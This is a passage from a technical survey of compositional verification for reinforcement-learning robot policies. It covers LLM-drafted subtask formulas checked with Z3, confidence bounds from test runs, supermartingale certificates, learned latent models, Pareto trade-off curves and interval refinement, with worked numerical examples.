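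AutoSpec can only repair an edge if the robot sometimes succeeds on it. Ambadkar and colleagues also combined AutoSpec with LSTS, an algorithm from *Logical Specifications-guided Dynamic Task Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) that uses the same kind of graph but is designed to minimise the total number of training steps. LSTS spread its training over many edges at once, and in a building of 100 rooms it never succeeded on the later ones, so AutoSpec had no successful runs from which to calculate a waypoint or a smaller region.

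### Subtasks drafted by a language model

A designer who does not want to write a formula can describe the task in English instead. *Reward Shaping and Action Masking for Compositional Tasks using Behavior Trees and LLMs* (Potteiger, Samaddar and colleagues, 2026) uses ChatGPT-5 to propose subtasks from such a description. In one task, a robot has to find a key in one of six rooms, unlock a door and reach a goal. ChatGPT-5 proposed four subtasks: open the door to the key's room, pick up the key, unlock the other door, and reach the goal.

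For each subtask, the model writes a formula that is true when the subtask is complete, another that is true when the robot is close enough to the relevant object, and lists of actions the robot may use. A fixed template combines these into a behaviour tree, a control structure that goes through its branches in order at every step and returns to an earlier branch if that branch's condition stops being true. For example, if the robot drops the key, the tree goes back to "pick up the key". During training, the tree gives a reward when a formula becomes true and a penalty when it becomes false again.

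Z3, a program that searches for solutions to logical constraints, checks the formulas on a symbolic model of the environment:

- Every run that completes the task must complete each subtask at some point.
- The robot must be close to the object just before it completes the subtask.
- The robot must be able to complete the whole task without undoing a completed subtask.
- There must be runs in which each formula is never true, which rules out formulas that are always true.

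If a check fails, the system sends the problem back to the language model. The model's first formula for opening a door was that the door is open. This failed the third check because the door's state no longer reads as "open" when the robot stands in the doorway. The model changed the formula to also accept a hidden door. In another task, Z3 found a run in which a block reached its target while the robot's gripper did not count as close to it. The model fixed this by increasing the distance that counts as close.

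The published formula for the third check is too weak. A run satisfies it if completing the task implies that every completed subtask stays complete, so any run that never completes the task also satisfies it. Since Z3 did reject the first door formula, the code presumably also requires the robot to complete the task.

A more important gap is that the checks don't show that completing every subtask is enough to complete the task, which composing subtasks requires. They show only that completing the task requires completing every subtask. Suppose the last formula were "within one square of the goal". Every run that reaches the goal also satisfies this formula, so it could pass all four checks, but a robot could satisfy it without reaching the goal. AutoSpec's theorem does provide the missing guarantee, since any run that satisfies its new formula also completes the original task. The gap does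 not invalidate the results of Potteiger and colleagues, who use the subtask formulas only as training rewards and measure success on the actual task. But anyone using those formulas as exit sets for separately trained policies would have to close it first.

The checks also rely on the symbolic model of the environment. Potteiger and colleagues built it to match the rules of their grid worlds exactly, but for a simulated robot arm the model is only approximate. Z3 checks runs of 25 steps, while a training episode can last up to 500. The system also treats a formula as correct if Z3 finds no counterexample within 15 minutes, although every check of the final formulas finished in under 10 minutes.

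Nobody verifies the policy, a single network that learns all the subtasks. The evidence for its reliability is its success rate. In the task with the key and six rooms, it succeeded on average at least 80% of the time with the restricted action lists and at most 70% without them.

*Temporal Behavior Trees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a behaviour tree as the specification, with signal temporal logic formulas as its leaves. An algorithm divides a recorded run among the subtasks and gives each part a quality score, so an engineer can see which subtask went badly. Each score describes only one run, so the engineer would still need many runs of a subtask to estimate its success bound.

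## Verifying one subsystem on its own

The composition theorem takes the success bounds as given, and Neary and colleagues estimate theirs from 300 test runs of each policy. Suppose each of the five subsystems on the detour succeeds in 297 of its 300 runs. The fractions multiply to 0.99⁵, or about 0.951, just above the required 0.95. But the theorem requires bounds no higher than the true success probabilities, and a fraction from 300 runs can easily be higher.

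### Lower bounds from test runs

A 95% lower confidence bound is a number calculated from test results by a method that overshoots the true probability in at most 5% of repeated experiments. Write α for this chance of error, and suppose that k of n independent runs from one fixed entry state succeed. Hoeffding's inequality gives the bound

k/n − √(ln(1/α) / 2n).

For 297 successes in 300 runs, this is 0.990 − 0.071, or about 0.92. The Clopper–Pearson bound uses the exact probability of each possible score. It is the value of p that solves

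Σ C(n, j) pʲ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ = α, with the sum running from j = k to n,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j runs out of n. A policy whose true success probability equals this bound would score 297 or better only 5% of the time. Here the bound is about 0.974. Hoeffding's bound is lower because its margin has to be wide enough for every true probability, including 0.5, where scores vary most. Scores near 1 vary much less, and the Clopper–Pearson bound takes advantage of this.

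Each of five such bounds may be too high 5% of the time, so if they are independent, the chance that at least one is too high can reach 23%. The simplest correction before multiplying them is to divide the allowed error equally among them by calculating each bound with α = 0.01. The product then holds with 95% confidence.

| Method | Each subsystem, α = 0.05 | Product of five | Each subsystem, α = 0.01 | Product of five |
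|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 0.919 | 0.66 | 0.902 | 0.60 |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0.974 | 0.88 | 0.967 | 0.85 |

More testing raises the guarantee slowly. Even with 2,970 successes in 3,000 runs for each subsystem, the uncorrected Clopper–Pearson product is only about 0.93. An equal split requires each subsystem to succeed with probability 0.9898, and a policy with a true success probability of 0.99 exceeds this by only 0.0002. Confirming that margin would take roughly 600,000 runs per subsystem. If the policy instead succeeds about 99.5% of the time, a little over 1,000 runs with five failures are enough. It may be easier to train a policy well beyond its requirement than to prove that it barely meets it.

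### What separate bounds cost in a long chain

With 20 subtasks and a target of 0.95, each subsystem needs a success probability of 0.95^(1/20), or about 0.9974. If all n runs succeed, the Clopper–Pearson bound is α^(1/n), so n has to be at least

ln(1/α) / ln(1/p) = 2.996 / 0.002565,

which comes to 1,169 runs of each subsystem without a single failure, or about 23,000 in total.

This calculation needs no correction for the number of subsystems, provided that the designer fixes all the requirements before testing and accepts the system only if every subsystem passes. A subsystem that falls short of its requirement passes its test at most 5% of the time. A correction is needed if the designer plans to keep whichever subsystems pass and use them elsewhere. With α = 0.05/20, the number of runs doubles to about 2,340 per subsystem. A correction is also needed if the requirements change in response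 to the scores, as they do in the training algorithm of Neary and colleagues.

Good policies will often fail a test that allows no failures. A policy that fails once in 2,000 runs is about five times as reliable as the task requires, but it has only a 56% chance of completing 1,169 runs without a failure. The chance that 20 such policies all pass is about one in 120,000. Allowing one failure raises the number of runs needed to about 1,850 per policy, and a realistic test plan would allow several failures.

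Most of this testing is needed only because each subsystem must have its own bound. Suppose the designer tests each of the 20 subsystems 59 times and combines the results in the order they were collected, so that the first run of every subsystem forms one simulated crossing, the second run forms another, and so on. A simulated crossing succeeds only if all 20 runs succeed, so its success probability is the product of the 20 subsystems' success probabilities. If that product were below 0.95, the chance of all 59 crossings succeeding would be less than 5%. So 59 failure-free runs of each subsystem, or 1,180 in total, establish a bound of 0.95 for the chain with 95% confidence. Taken separately, the same runs would establish a bound of only about 0.95 for each subsystem, and multiplying those bounds would give about 0.36 for the chain.

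The same method improves the result for the detour. Its 1,500 runs form 300 simulated crossings, of which at most 15 fail. The Clopper–Pearson bound for 285 successes in 300 is about 0.924, which is much better than 0.85 but still short of the target. The bound applies only to this combination of subsystems. A designer who wants to reuse one of them in another labyrinth needs a bound for that subsystem alone, which takes more test runs.

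A 100% success rate in testing also needs a confidence bound. *Assume/Guarantee Contracts for the Compositional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Heterogeneous Teams* (Klukas and Neary, 2026) attaches a time limit and a required success probability to each subtask, and reports 100% success in the final evaluations of five training seeds on each of three benchmarks. A hundred failure-free runs of a policy show, with 95% confidence, that it succeeds with probability at least 0.970, and a thousand raise that bound to 0.997. Five successful training runs out of five show, with the same confidence, only that a new training run on the same benchmark would succeed with probability at least 0.55.

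### Average and worst entry states

So far, every run has started in the same state. If each run starts in an entry state chosen uniformly at random, the same formulas bound the average success probability over the entry set, but the theorem requires a bound on the lowest success probability from any entry state.

When there are few entry states, the average success probability limits how bad the worst one can be. With m equally likely entry states, the worst one accounts for 1/m of the runs, so its failure probability is at most m times the average failure probability. If the average success probability is at least 0.974 and there are four entry states, the worst state succeeds with probability at least 1 − 4 × 0.026, or about 0.90. With 40 entry states, this lower bound is negative, so it gives no information.

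Testing each entry state separately is better. To establish a success probability of at least 0.9898 from every state, the policy needs 293 failure-free runs from each one. The designer does not have to correct for the number of states, because a false result would require the policy to pass the test from its worst state. Separate testing is practical in the grid labyrinth, where the entry sets are short lists of positions and directions.

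In the rolling-ball labyrinth, an entry state consists of four real numbers, so nobody can test every state. Dividing the range of each number into ten parts gives up to 10,000 cells, and running 300 tests from one point in each could take three million runs. The results would cover only the tested points unless the designer also knew how quickly the success probability can change between nearby states. It can change abruptly near the corner of a wall, where one ball clears the corner and another, a millimetre to the side, hits it. If nothing in the environment or the policy is random, every entry state leads to certain success or certain failure, so a single failing state reduces the worst-case bound to 0, however well the policy does on average.

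It is still worth using an optimiser to search for the entry states from which the subsystem fails most often, because it can find a weakness that uniform sampling would miss. But a search that finds nothing doesn't establish a bound on the failure probability.

Sampling is unnecessary when the transition probabilities are known and there are few states. The grid labyrinth has 1,600 states and a known slip probability, so one could evaluate the policy network once in each state and then calculate xₖ(s), which gives the exact success probability from every entry state at once.

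### Following every trajectory at once

When the state is continuous, a verification tool can calculate the regions the system could reach over time from anywhere in the entry set, as in the racing-car experiments. The entry set is the precondition and the exit set is the postcondition. If the calculated regions never touch an unsafe state and end up entirely inside the exit set within the time limit, the policy succeeds from every entry state.

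Whether the method works depends on how accurate these regions are. Suppose a robot's distance from the centre line of a doorway is x and its network outputs the correction u = −0.5x, so that the next distance is x + u. The true distance halves at every step, so a robot that starts anywhere between −1 and 1 is within 0.001 of the centre line after ten steps. A crude tool calculates the ranges of x and u separately, as −1 to 1 and −0.5 to 0.5, and adds them to get a range of −1.5 to 1.5 for the next distance. This ignores the fact that u is negative whenever x is positive. After ten steps, the calculated range extends to about 58 on either side of the centre line.

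Splitting the entry set helps, because the error is proportional to the width of each piece. The crude tool would need about 580 pieces to show that the robot ends within 0.1 of the centre line. With two independent coordinates like this, it would need about 580², or 340,000. A better tool approximates the network's output as a function of its input. If it can show that u is within 0.01 of −0.5x, the errors shrink with x, and the final range is about 0.02 on either side with no splitting at all. Good approximations are harder to find for a large network with a complicated input, which is one reason the racing car's laser readings made Jothimurugan's verification problems so slow to solve.

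*Compositional Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers* (Ivanov, Jothimurugan and colleagues, 2021) applied this approach to a composition of neural controllers. Its procedure assumes deterministic dynamics, in which the same state and action always lead to the same next state, as *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2023) points out. A subsystem that passes therefore has a success bound of 1, and so does a chain of such subsystems of any length. This is a great advantage over multiplying test results, but the bound holds only if the model of the dynamics is accurate.

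Random disturbances don't fit this method well. A tool can add every possible disturbance to its regions, but it then has to allow for the worst one at every step. In the grid labyrinth, it would have to allow for the robot slipping on every move, so no policy could be proved safe next to the lava. The method suits disturbances that are nearly always small. Suppose the tool proves success for every disturbance up to some size, and at each step the disturbance exceeds that size with probability at most η. Over T steps, at least one disturbance is too large with probability at most Tη, so the subsystem succeeds with probability at least 1 − Tη. To guarantee a success probability of 0.99 over 100 steps, η can be at most one in 10,000.

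### Certificates for random environments

For their warehouse robot, Lutz and colleagues use a certificate called a reach-avoid supermartingale, which accounts for randomness directly. Its value V must fall on average as the robot moves and must be at least λ in every unsafe state. The robot then succeeds with probability at least 1 − 1/λ from every entry state, which is the kind of worst-case bound that the composition theorem needs.

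Žikelić and colleagues train the policy and the certificate V together, both as neural networks. Training alone does not ensure that V falls on average everywhere, so a separate program has to check this. Checking a finite number of points is enough if the state space is bounded and the dynamics, the policy and V all change at a limited rate. Suppose the average fall in V changes by at most K per unit of distance, and every state is within a distance r of some grid point. If V falls by more than Kr on average at a grid point, it also falls on average at every state within r of that point. Points where the check fails are added to the training data, and training and checking are repeated.

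The check requires the dynamics and the disturbance distribution because it averages over all possible next states. The amount of computation also grows quickly with the number of state dimensions. With 300 divisions per coordinate, a two-dimensional state needs 90,000 grid points, and the four coordinates of the rolling ball would need 8.1 billion.

#### The nine-room experiment

Žikelić and colleagues tested the method on a point that moves through nine rooms in a square measuring three units on each side. The point can move up to 0.1 units in each direction per step, with random noise, and must get from the middle of one corner room to the middle of the opposite one without touching a wall. A policy trained on the whole task occasionally hit a wall, and the attempt to produce a certificate for it timed out.

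The researchers then divided the task into a graph of subtasks between the room centres and allowed four hours for each subtask. The program processed each region after its predecessors, searched for the highest certifiable bound on each edge, and multiplied the bounds along each path. It skipped edges from any region whose best product was below the required probability, because adding edges can only lower the product. Each bound held from every state in an edge's entry region, so it did not depend on how the point had arrived there. This avoids the problem in DiRL, where the first route to reach a region determines how well the next policy does.

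The program certified nine subtasks, with bounds from 0.577 to 0.751. The best complete route used three of them, with bounds of 0.723, 0.615 and 0.745. These multiply to about 0.33, the published guarantee for the whole task. Dividing the task made it possible to prove a guarantee, which the direct method had failed to do. But a target of 0.95 would have required a bound of about 0.983 for each of the three subsystems, and the highest was 0.745.

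The policies probably perform much better than their certified bounds, since none of the published trajectories touches a wall. The bounds are probably low because the slope of V is limited. Žikelić and colleagues report that V changed by at most 5 per unit of distance in their experiments. Neighbouring room centres are one unit apart, so a wall between two rooms is about half a unit from a starting point. V starts at no more than 1, so it can be at most about 3.5 at the wall. With λ = 3.5, the bound 1 − 1/λ is about 0.71, in the same range as the published results. A bound of 0.983 would need a λ of about 59 and a slope more than 20 times steeper. The grid would then have to be finer by the same factor, with roughly 500 times as many points in two dimensions.

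#### A tighter bound, and a time limit

Žikelić and colleagues also prove a better bound for the same kind of certificate. Suppose that V shrinks on average by a factor of γ at each step, that it changes by at most L per unit of distance, and that the robot moves at most Δ per step. V then needs at least

N = ⌊(λ − 1) / (LΔ)⌋

steps to climb from 1 to λ, and it shrinks on average throughout. This lowers the probability of ever reaching λ from 1/λ to γᴺ/λ, so the success bound becomes 1 − γᴺ/λ.

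The paper's example uses γ = 0.99, L = 5, Δ = 0.1 and λ = 100, for which the old bound is 0.99 and the new one is nearly 0.999. These values cannot apply to the nine rooms, because they imply that the robot needs about 200 steps of 0.1 units to reach the nearest unsafe state. That is a distance of 20 units, and the square is only three units wide. With a wall half a unit away, N is at most 5, and γᴺ reduces the failure probability by only about 5%. The new bound helps much more when a robot starts far from any unsafe state.

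The certificate proves that the robot reaches the target eventually, while a subtask specification also sets a time limit. The same shrinking factor closes this gap. Suppose V is at least δ everywhere outside the target. If the robot is still on its way after T steps, V is at least δ at that point, but the average of V over such runs has shrunk to at most γᵀ. The probability of still being on the way is therefore at most γᵀ/δ, and

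P(success within T steps) ≥ 1 − 1/λ − γᵀ/δ.

With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, a limit of 1,000 steps lowers the guaranteed probability by about 0.004, so a designer can put a certified subsystem into the high-level model and keep its deadline. Test runs could not replace the certificate in a task with no time limit because, as Žikelić and colleagues note, a run that has not yet reached its target might still do so.

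### Calculating with a learned model

Often a simulator is available but a formula for the dynamics is not. In *Composing Reinforcement Learning Policies with Formal Guarantees*, Delgrange and colleagues use the simulator to learn a small latent model of each room, then calculate the policy's success in that model. One neural network maps each real state to one of a finite number of latent states, and another learns the transition probabilities between them. The policy takes only the latent state as input, so it can control both the real room and the model. Training alternates between improving the policy and improving the model.

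The model has few enough states for an exact calculation, but the result is useful only if the model resembles the room. Delgrange and colleagues measure the difference by the transition loss L. At each step, they compare the real distribution of the next latent state with the distribution in the model. The total variation distance between the two is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, and L is its average over the states that the policy visits. They prove that the values in the room and in the model differ on average by at most

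γL / (1 − γ).

The value here is the discounted probability of success, where a success after t steps counts as γᵗ. A similar bound for the starting states replaces the factor γ with the average episode length, so it is usually much looser.

Calculating L directly requires the real transition probabilities, so Delgrange and colleagues estimate it from simulated steps. They average the probabilities that the model assigned to the next states that occurred, then subtract this average from 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 15,000 steps are enough for this estimate plus 0.01 to exceed L with 95% confidence. They call such bounds "probably approximately correct", meaning that the result is within a stated error with a stated confidence.

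The published estimates of the loss range from 0.48 to 0.78 in a grid world and from 0.32 to 0.48 in rooms from the video game *Doom*. With γ = 0.99, even the smallest estimate gives an average error bound of about 32, which is uninformative because the values lie between 0 and 1. To guarantee an average error of at most 0.05, the loss would have to be at most about 0.0005.

Part of the difficulty comes from how the loss is estimated. Suppose an adversary moves left or right with equal probability, and the model correctly predicts those probabilities. The true loss is 0, but the estimated loss is 0.5 because the model gave a probability of only 0.5 to whichever move occurred. The more random a room is, the higher its estimated loss, however good the model is. The published losses may therefore reflect the adversaries' random movement more than errors in the models.

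Comparing the models directly with simulated runs gives more information about their accuracy. Each row below describes a complete controller, with policies for single rooms and a planner that chooses among them.

| Environment | Observed success | Discounted value in the model | Observed discounted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, 9 rooms, 1 life | 0.55 | 0.138 | 0.075 |
| Grid, 9 rooms, 3 lives | 0.70 | 0.434 | 0.010 |
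| Grid, 25 rooms, 5 lives | 0.57 | 0.346 | 0.008 |
| *Doom*, 8 adversaries | 0.89 | 0.242 | 0.234 |
| *Doom*, 20 adversaries | 0.39 | 0.087 | 0.069 |

The *Doom* models were accurate. In the grid world, the model's value was far too high, by a factor of more than 40 in two of these rows. In every published case, the model's value was still lower than the undiscounted success rate, as a designer would want from a success bound, but the theorem does not guarantee this. It happened because discounting reduces the value of slow successes.

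The losses also depend on where training starts. Delgrange and colleagues train each policy alone in a room, but in use, the robot's starting states depend on the planner. If training rarely visits some of those states, the average loss barely reflects the losses there. They prove that the guarantees carry over if training covers every state that the robot can visit in use, but the bound on the error includes an unspecified constant. In an earlier version of the paper, they gave a formula for this constant, under the further condition that training and use have the same possible entry states. The formula raises the largest ratio between an entry state's probability in training and in use, in either direction, to the power of the number of states. With a ratio of 1.1 and only 100 states, the result is about 14,000. The theorem shows that better models of the rooms lead to a better prediction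 for the whole task, but it does not provide a usable bound on the error.

This approach needs much less prior knowledge than a supermartingale does, since it requires only a simulator. The same four policies, one for each direction, worked in grids of 9 and 25 rooms, but in a grid of 49 rooms the robot reached its goal in fewer than 3% of runs.

### Limits in 2026

The obstacles these experiments ran into still exist. Delgrange (2026) writes in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* that methods that build verification into training assume an accurate model of everything relevant to safety, need fully known and differentiable dynamics, or fail to scale to large domains. He also describes current estimates of a learned model's error as conservative and often tied to the model's training data.

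Delgrange gives the example of a delivery robot that trains mostly in a warehouse's main corridor and then finds a shortcut. The robot's model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but the robot has rarely been there and has never met the forklifts that use it. The model's average error over the training data would barely reflect this problem. Delgrange proposes estimating the model's error separately for different parts of the environment and updating the estimates as the robot collects data, so that a verifier can mark the shortcut as uncertified until there is enough evidence. The paper sets out a research agenda and doesn't include an algorithm or experiments. In this framework, local estimates would be especially useful at a subsystem's entry states, because a designer needs to know which of those states the tests have hardly covered.

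## What a single success probability leaves out

The high-level model uses only one number from each subsystem's verification, its success bound. This bound leaves out where the robot is after a failure, which exit it took after a success, and how much its chance of success depends on where it started. Without this information, the guarantee can be much lower than the real success probability, and a designer can end up picking the worse of two policies.

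### Failures that need not end the task

Suppose a subsystem reaches the goal with probability 0.9 and otherwise ends in a side corridor, from which a second subsystem reaches the goal with probability 0.9. A robot that can use both succeeds with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99. Neary and colleagues stop the run at the first failure, so the predicted and actual success probabilities for their system are both 0.9.

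The prediction is accurate, but the design wastes training. If the task requires a success probability of 0.95, the algorithm will keep training the first subsystem, even though a rule for starting the other subsystem in the corridor would be enough.

To add such a rule, the designer gives the subsystem a recovery set R as well as its exit set F. The subtask specification then has two bounds, which must hold from every entry state:

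- the robot reaches F within the time limit with probability at least p;
- the robot either reaches F or is in R when time runs out, with probability at least r.

Let V_F and V_R be the guaranteed chances of finishing the task from F and from R, with V_F at least as large as V_R. If the robot really ends in F with probability q_F and in R with probability q_R, its chance of finishing the task is at least

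q_F V_F + q_R V_R = q_F (V_F − V_R) + (q_F + q_R) V_R ≥ p V_F + (r − p) V_R.

The high-level model can therefore assign probability p to success, r − p to recovery and 1 − r to failure. With p = 0.9, r = 0.99, V_F = 1 and V_R = 0.9, the guarantee is 0.981. If V_R is larger than V_F, the designer has to lower it to V_F in the calculation, because the real robot may reach F more often than p and R less often than r − p.

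Like an exit set, the recovery set R must lie inside the entry set of whatever runs next, and the robot must be able to detect that it is in R.

A retry is the special case in which R is the subsystem's own entry set. The policy for the upper lava room had an estimated success probability of 0.88. Suppose that 10% of its runs ended in a timeout back at the entrance and 2% ended in lava. One retry would raise the success probability to 0.88 + 0.10 × 0.88 = 0.968, and unlimited retries would raise it to 0.88 / 0.90, or about 0.978. If all the failures ended in lava, the success probability of a single attempt would still be 0.88, but retrying would not raise it.

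The calculation for retries is safe only with bounds that hold from every entry state. In a deterministic ball labyrinth, for example, a policy might always succeed from 90% of the entry states and always return the ball to its starting point from the other 10%. Its average success probability is 0.9, and one retry does not raise it, because the retry starts from the same state and fails in the same way. Calculating from the average would wrongly give 0.99.

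Retries can also magnify small errors in the bounds. Watanabe, van der Vegt and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Curves for Compositionally Model Checking String Diagrams of MDPs*, give an example in which each attempt returns to the start with probability 0.99 and succeeds with a probability between 0.001 and 0.009. The chance of eventual success is then between 0.001 / 0.01 = 0.1 and 0.009 / 0.01 = 0.9, so an uncertainty of 0.008 about one attempt becomes 0.8 about the result. In the lava room, where 10% of attempts would lead to another, the same uncertainty would grow only to about 0.009.

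### Two exits of unequal value

Watanabe and colleagues also describe a room with two doors and a choice between two policies. Policy a reaches the first door with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.4. Policy b reaches them with probabilities 0.3 and 0.1. Which policy is better depends on what lies behind the doors:

| Success after the first door | Success after the second door | Whole task with a | Whole task with b |
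|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.54 | 0.36 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.26 | 0.29 |

No single number for each policy gives the right choice in both rows. Choosing the policy with the higher probability of leaving by either door always selects a, with 0.6 against 0.4 for b, while choosing by the probability of leaving by the first door always selects b.

A single number also makes the guarantee loose. If both doors belong to one exit set, the next subsystem's bound has to hold from the worse door. In the second row, the guarantee for policy a is then 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, less than half of the actual success probability of 0.26.

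The specification therefore has to be a vector, with a separate minimum probability for each door. Even a vector can lose information when the robot's exit depends on where it starts. Suppose the robot leaves only by the first door from one entry state and only by the second door from another, each time with probability 0.95. The minimum for each door across the two states is 0, so the vector is (0, 0), although the robot leaves with probability 0.95 from either state. Adding a bound on the total probability of leaving, as in the formula for recovery, solves this problem, as does splitting the entry set in two.

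### Trade-off curves

A designer who trains the room before the rest of the building exists does not know which row of the table will apply. Watanabe and colleagues therefore keep every policy that could turn out to be best. They plot each policy as a point whose coordinates are its probabilities of reaching the exits. The Pareto curve is the set of achievable points where no exit's probability can be raised without lowering another's. If a and b are the corners of the curve, the straight line between them is also on it, because a robot can choose between the two policies at random. If it tosses a fair coin, for example, it reaches each exit with probability 0.25.

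Only the corners of the set of achievable exit probabilities matter for the final choice. The success probability of the whole task is a sum of the exit probabilities, each weighted by the chance of success from that exit, and such a sum always reaches its maximum at a corner. A deterministic, memoryless policy can achieve each corner.

The algorithm finds the corners by trying different weights. For the room above:

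1. With equal weights on the doors, policy a is best. The algorithm records (0.2, 0.4) as achievable and learns that no policy leaves the room with a total probability above 0.6.
2. With all the weight on the first door, policy b is best. The algorithm records (0.3, 0.1) and learns that no policy reaches the first door with probability above 0.3.
3. With weights of 0.75 and 0.25, a and b both score 0.25. No policy scores more, so nothing lies beyond the line between them, and this part of the curve is complete.

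In a larger room the curve may have a huge number of corners, so the algorithm stops when its inner and outer bounds are within a chosen distance of each other. Both bounds are still correct.

Next, the algorithm replaces the room with a much smaller model, a shortcut Markov decision process, with one state for each entrance and exit and one action for each corner of the curve. Here, action a leads to the first door with probability 0.2, to the second with 0.4, and to a failure state with 0.4. The shortcut is like the high-level model of Neary and colleagues, except that each action can have several successful outcomes and each room has several actions.

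A string diagram describes how the rooms fit together. One of its two operations connects the exits of one model to the entrances of the next, and the other places two models side by side without connecting them. Doors can work in both directions, so a robot may re-enter a room it has left. The algorithm combines the shortcuts in the order the diagram gives and calculates a new curve after each combination. Watanabe and colleagues prove that if the curves are exact, the shortcuts allow the same probabilities as the complete model.

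When the curves are approximate, errors can grow as models are combined in sequence. In one example, the first model reaches one exit with probability 0.3 to 0.4 and another with probability 0.2 to 0.3. The next model succeeds with probability 0.7 to 0.75 from the first exit and 0.6 to 0.65 from the second. The lower bound for the pair is 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.33, and the upper bound is 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.65 = 0.495. Errors of 0.1 in the first model and 0.05 in the second therefore produce an error of 0.165 for the pair. An error can also disappear if it concerns a room that the best route avoids.

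#### How far the method scales

Watanabe and colleagues tested a prototype with a limit of 15 minutes and 16 gigabytes of memory. In a 250-by-250 arrangement of large rooms with one-way doors, the complete model had about 660 million states, too many for the ordinary method to store. The prototype took 58 seconds with a tolerance of 0.01 for each curve and 141 seconds with 0.0001. It was fast because the 62,500 rooms were copies of 14 different ones, so it could reuse each curve.

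These runs are weak evidence about reliable systems, because the robot's chance of crossing all those rooms, which contain holes, must have been close to zero. The final bounds differed by about 5 × 10⁻²³, and the prototype's number format can represent a gap that small only between numbers below about one in a million. A similar grid with dice games in its rooms is more informative. With a tolerance of 0.01, the prototype took 46 seconds and the bounds differed by 1, so the result was useless. With a tolerance of 0.0001, it took 88 seconds and the bounds differed by 0.0007.

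Rooms with two-way doors were much harder. For a 100-by-100 grid of small rooms, the ordinary method finished in 19 seconds, while the prototype ran out of time. A room with four exits has a four-dimensional curve, which takes many more points to approximate. This is a serious limitation for buildings, where most doors work both ways.

The method also requires known transition probabilities. A designer could extend the idea to learned policies by training several for each room, each with different rewards for the exits, and estimating a vector for each policy. The high-level model would then treat each policy as a separate action. If the vectors were valid lower bounds, the result would be one too. But training gives no upper bound, so the designer would not know how much better an untried policy might be.

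### Intervals, refined where they matter

Some systems have too many subtasks to analyse individually. *Abstraction-Refinement for Hierarchical Probabilistic Models* (Junges and Spaan, 2022) begins with a wide interval for each subtask's result and narrows only the intervals that affect the overall answer.

Junges and Spaan give the example of a program that sends a token over an unreliable channel. Each attempt succeeds with probability p, and both the token and its acknowledgement have to get through, so one transmission takes 2/p units of time on average. The channel's quality changes between transmissions, with p ranging from 0.32 to about 0.78. The average time is therefore between 2.56 and 6.25 units for one transmission and between 7.68 and 18.75 for three. Junges and Spaan divide the channels into a poor group, with p up to 0.4, and a good group, with p of at least 0.5. A transmission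 takes between 5 and 6.25 units on average in the poor group and between 2.56 and 4 in the good one. Using these intervals narrows the range for the total to between 10.12 and 14.25. The exact answer is about 12.3.

The procedure keeps splitting groups until the lower bound is at least a chosen fraction of the upper bound. It prioritises groups with wide intervals that the system is likely to visit often. The runtimes below, in seconds, compare it with analysing every subtask separately. All three models have at least 100 million states.

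| Benchmark | Subtask models | Every subtask separately | Bounds within 90% | Bounds within 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mail | 236,802 | 738 | 43 | 130 |
| corr | 624 | 689 | 313 | 568 |
| netw | 9,801 | 23 | 33 | 46 |

The savings shrink as the required precision rises, and there are none in the last row. This matters for a task that must succeed with probability at least 0.95, because an interval from 0.90 to 1.00 satisfies the 90% rule but does not show whether the task meets its specification.

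Junges and Spaan also assume that the best policy for a subtask is part of a best policy for the whole system. This is true if the subtask has only one exit or involves no choices. They extend the method to subtasks that either succeed or fail, as long as success is always the better outcome. The room with policies a and b does not meet these conditions, so it needs a trade-off curve.

Their rule for choosing what to refine could also guide testing. Each subsystem's test runs give lower and upper confidence bounds, and the next runs would go to the subsystem with the widest interval after weighting each width by how often the robot is expected to use that subsystem.

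### The worst entry state or the likely ones

Suppose that subsystem B succeeds with probability 0.99 from most of its entry states but only 0.80 from a corner by the door. Subsystem A runs before it and finishes in that corner in 2% of its successful runs. Once A has succeeded, B's chance of success is 0.98 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.80, or about 0.986, whereas the bound for the worst entry state is 0.80.

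As in DiRL, the higher figure holds only until an engineer retrains A. If A then finishes in the corner 30% of the time, B's success probability falls to 0.933.

As a compromise, the designer can add to A's interface a guarantee that at most 5% of its successful runs end in the corner.

| What the designer knows about A's exits | Guarantee for B | What to do after A changes |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the exit set | 0.80 | Nothing |
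| At most 5% in the corner | 0.98 | Check A against the 5% limit |
| The exact distribution | 0.986 | Calculate B's average again, and retest B if A reaches new states |

The compromise keeps almost all of the higher guarantee, and the engineers can still train A and B separately. It in effect treats the corner as a second exit, so the recovery formula applies with the corner as R. If A succeeds with probability at least 0.97 and stays within the 5% limit from every entry state, the guarantee for the pair is about 0.951. With only one number for each subsystem, the guarantee would be 0.97 × 0.80, or about 0.776.

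A designer could divide the entry set more finely, but the amount of testing grows quickly. With ten groups of states at each door, each subsystem would need a ten-by-ten table of how often it goes from each entrance group to each exit group. Two or three groups are enough if only a few states are difficult.

### Training policies to hand over well

All of these calculations take the policies as given. A better remedy may be to train A to avoid the corner.

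In their work on robust subtasks, Jothimurugan and colleagues show how separately trained policies fail at handovers. A robot starts at the bottom of a room with L-shaped walls and three exits, on the left, on the right and at the top. Each exit leads to an identical room. A policy that only tries to reach an exit may pass through the exit's left half, from which the right exit of the next room is hard to reach. Their racing car has the same problem, since it may finish a segment close to a wall and facing it.

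One of the methods they compared trains the next policy from these awkward states, adding the states in which the robot finishes each subtask to the starting states for training. The resulting policies still could not complete long sequences. They had practised starting from bad positions, but their rewards did not discourage them from finishing in one.

Jothimurugan and colleagues add the missing incentive. When a policy finishes its subtask in state s, it receives an extra reward equal to

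min over σ′ of V(s, σ′),

where σ′ is any subtask that might come next and V(s, σ′) is the estimated future reward if it does. A racing policy therefore learns to finish each segment facing straight ahead, because this is a good position even for the hardest next segment. For environments with finitely many states and actions, they prove that a learning algorithm based on this rule converges to the best worst-case value.

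The experiments used sequences of up to five rooms and up to 25 track segments. One opponent chose the next subtask at random, and another searched for the sequence most likely to cause a failure. The new method outperformed all four alternatives against both opponents.

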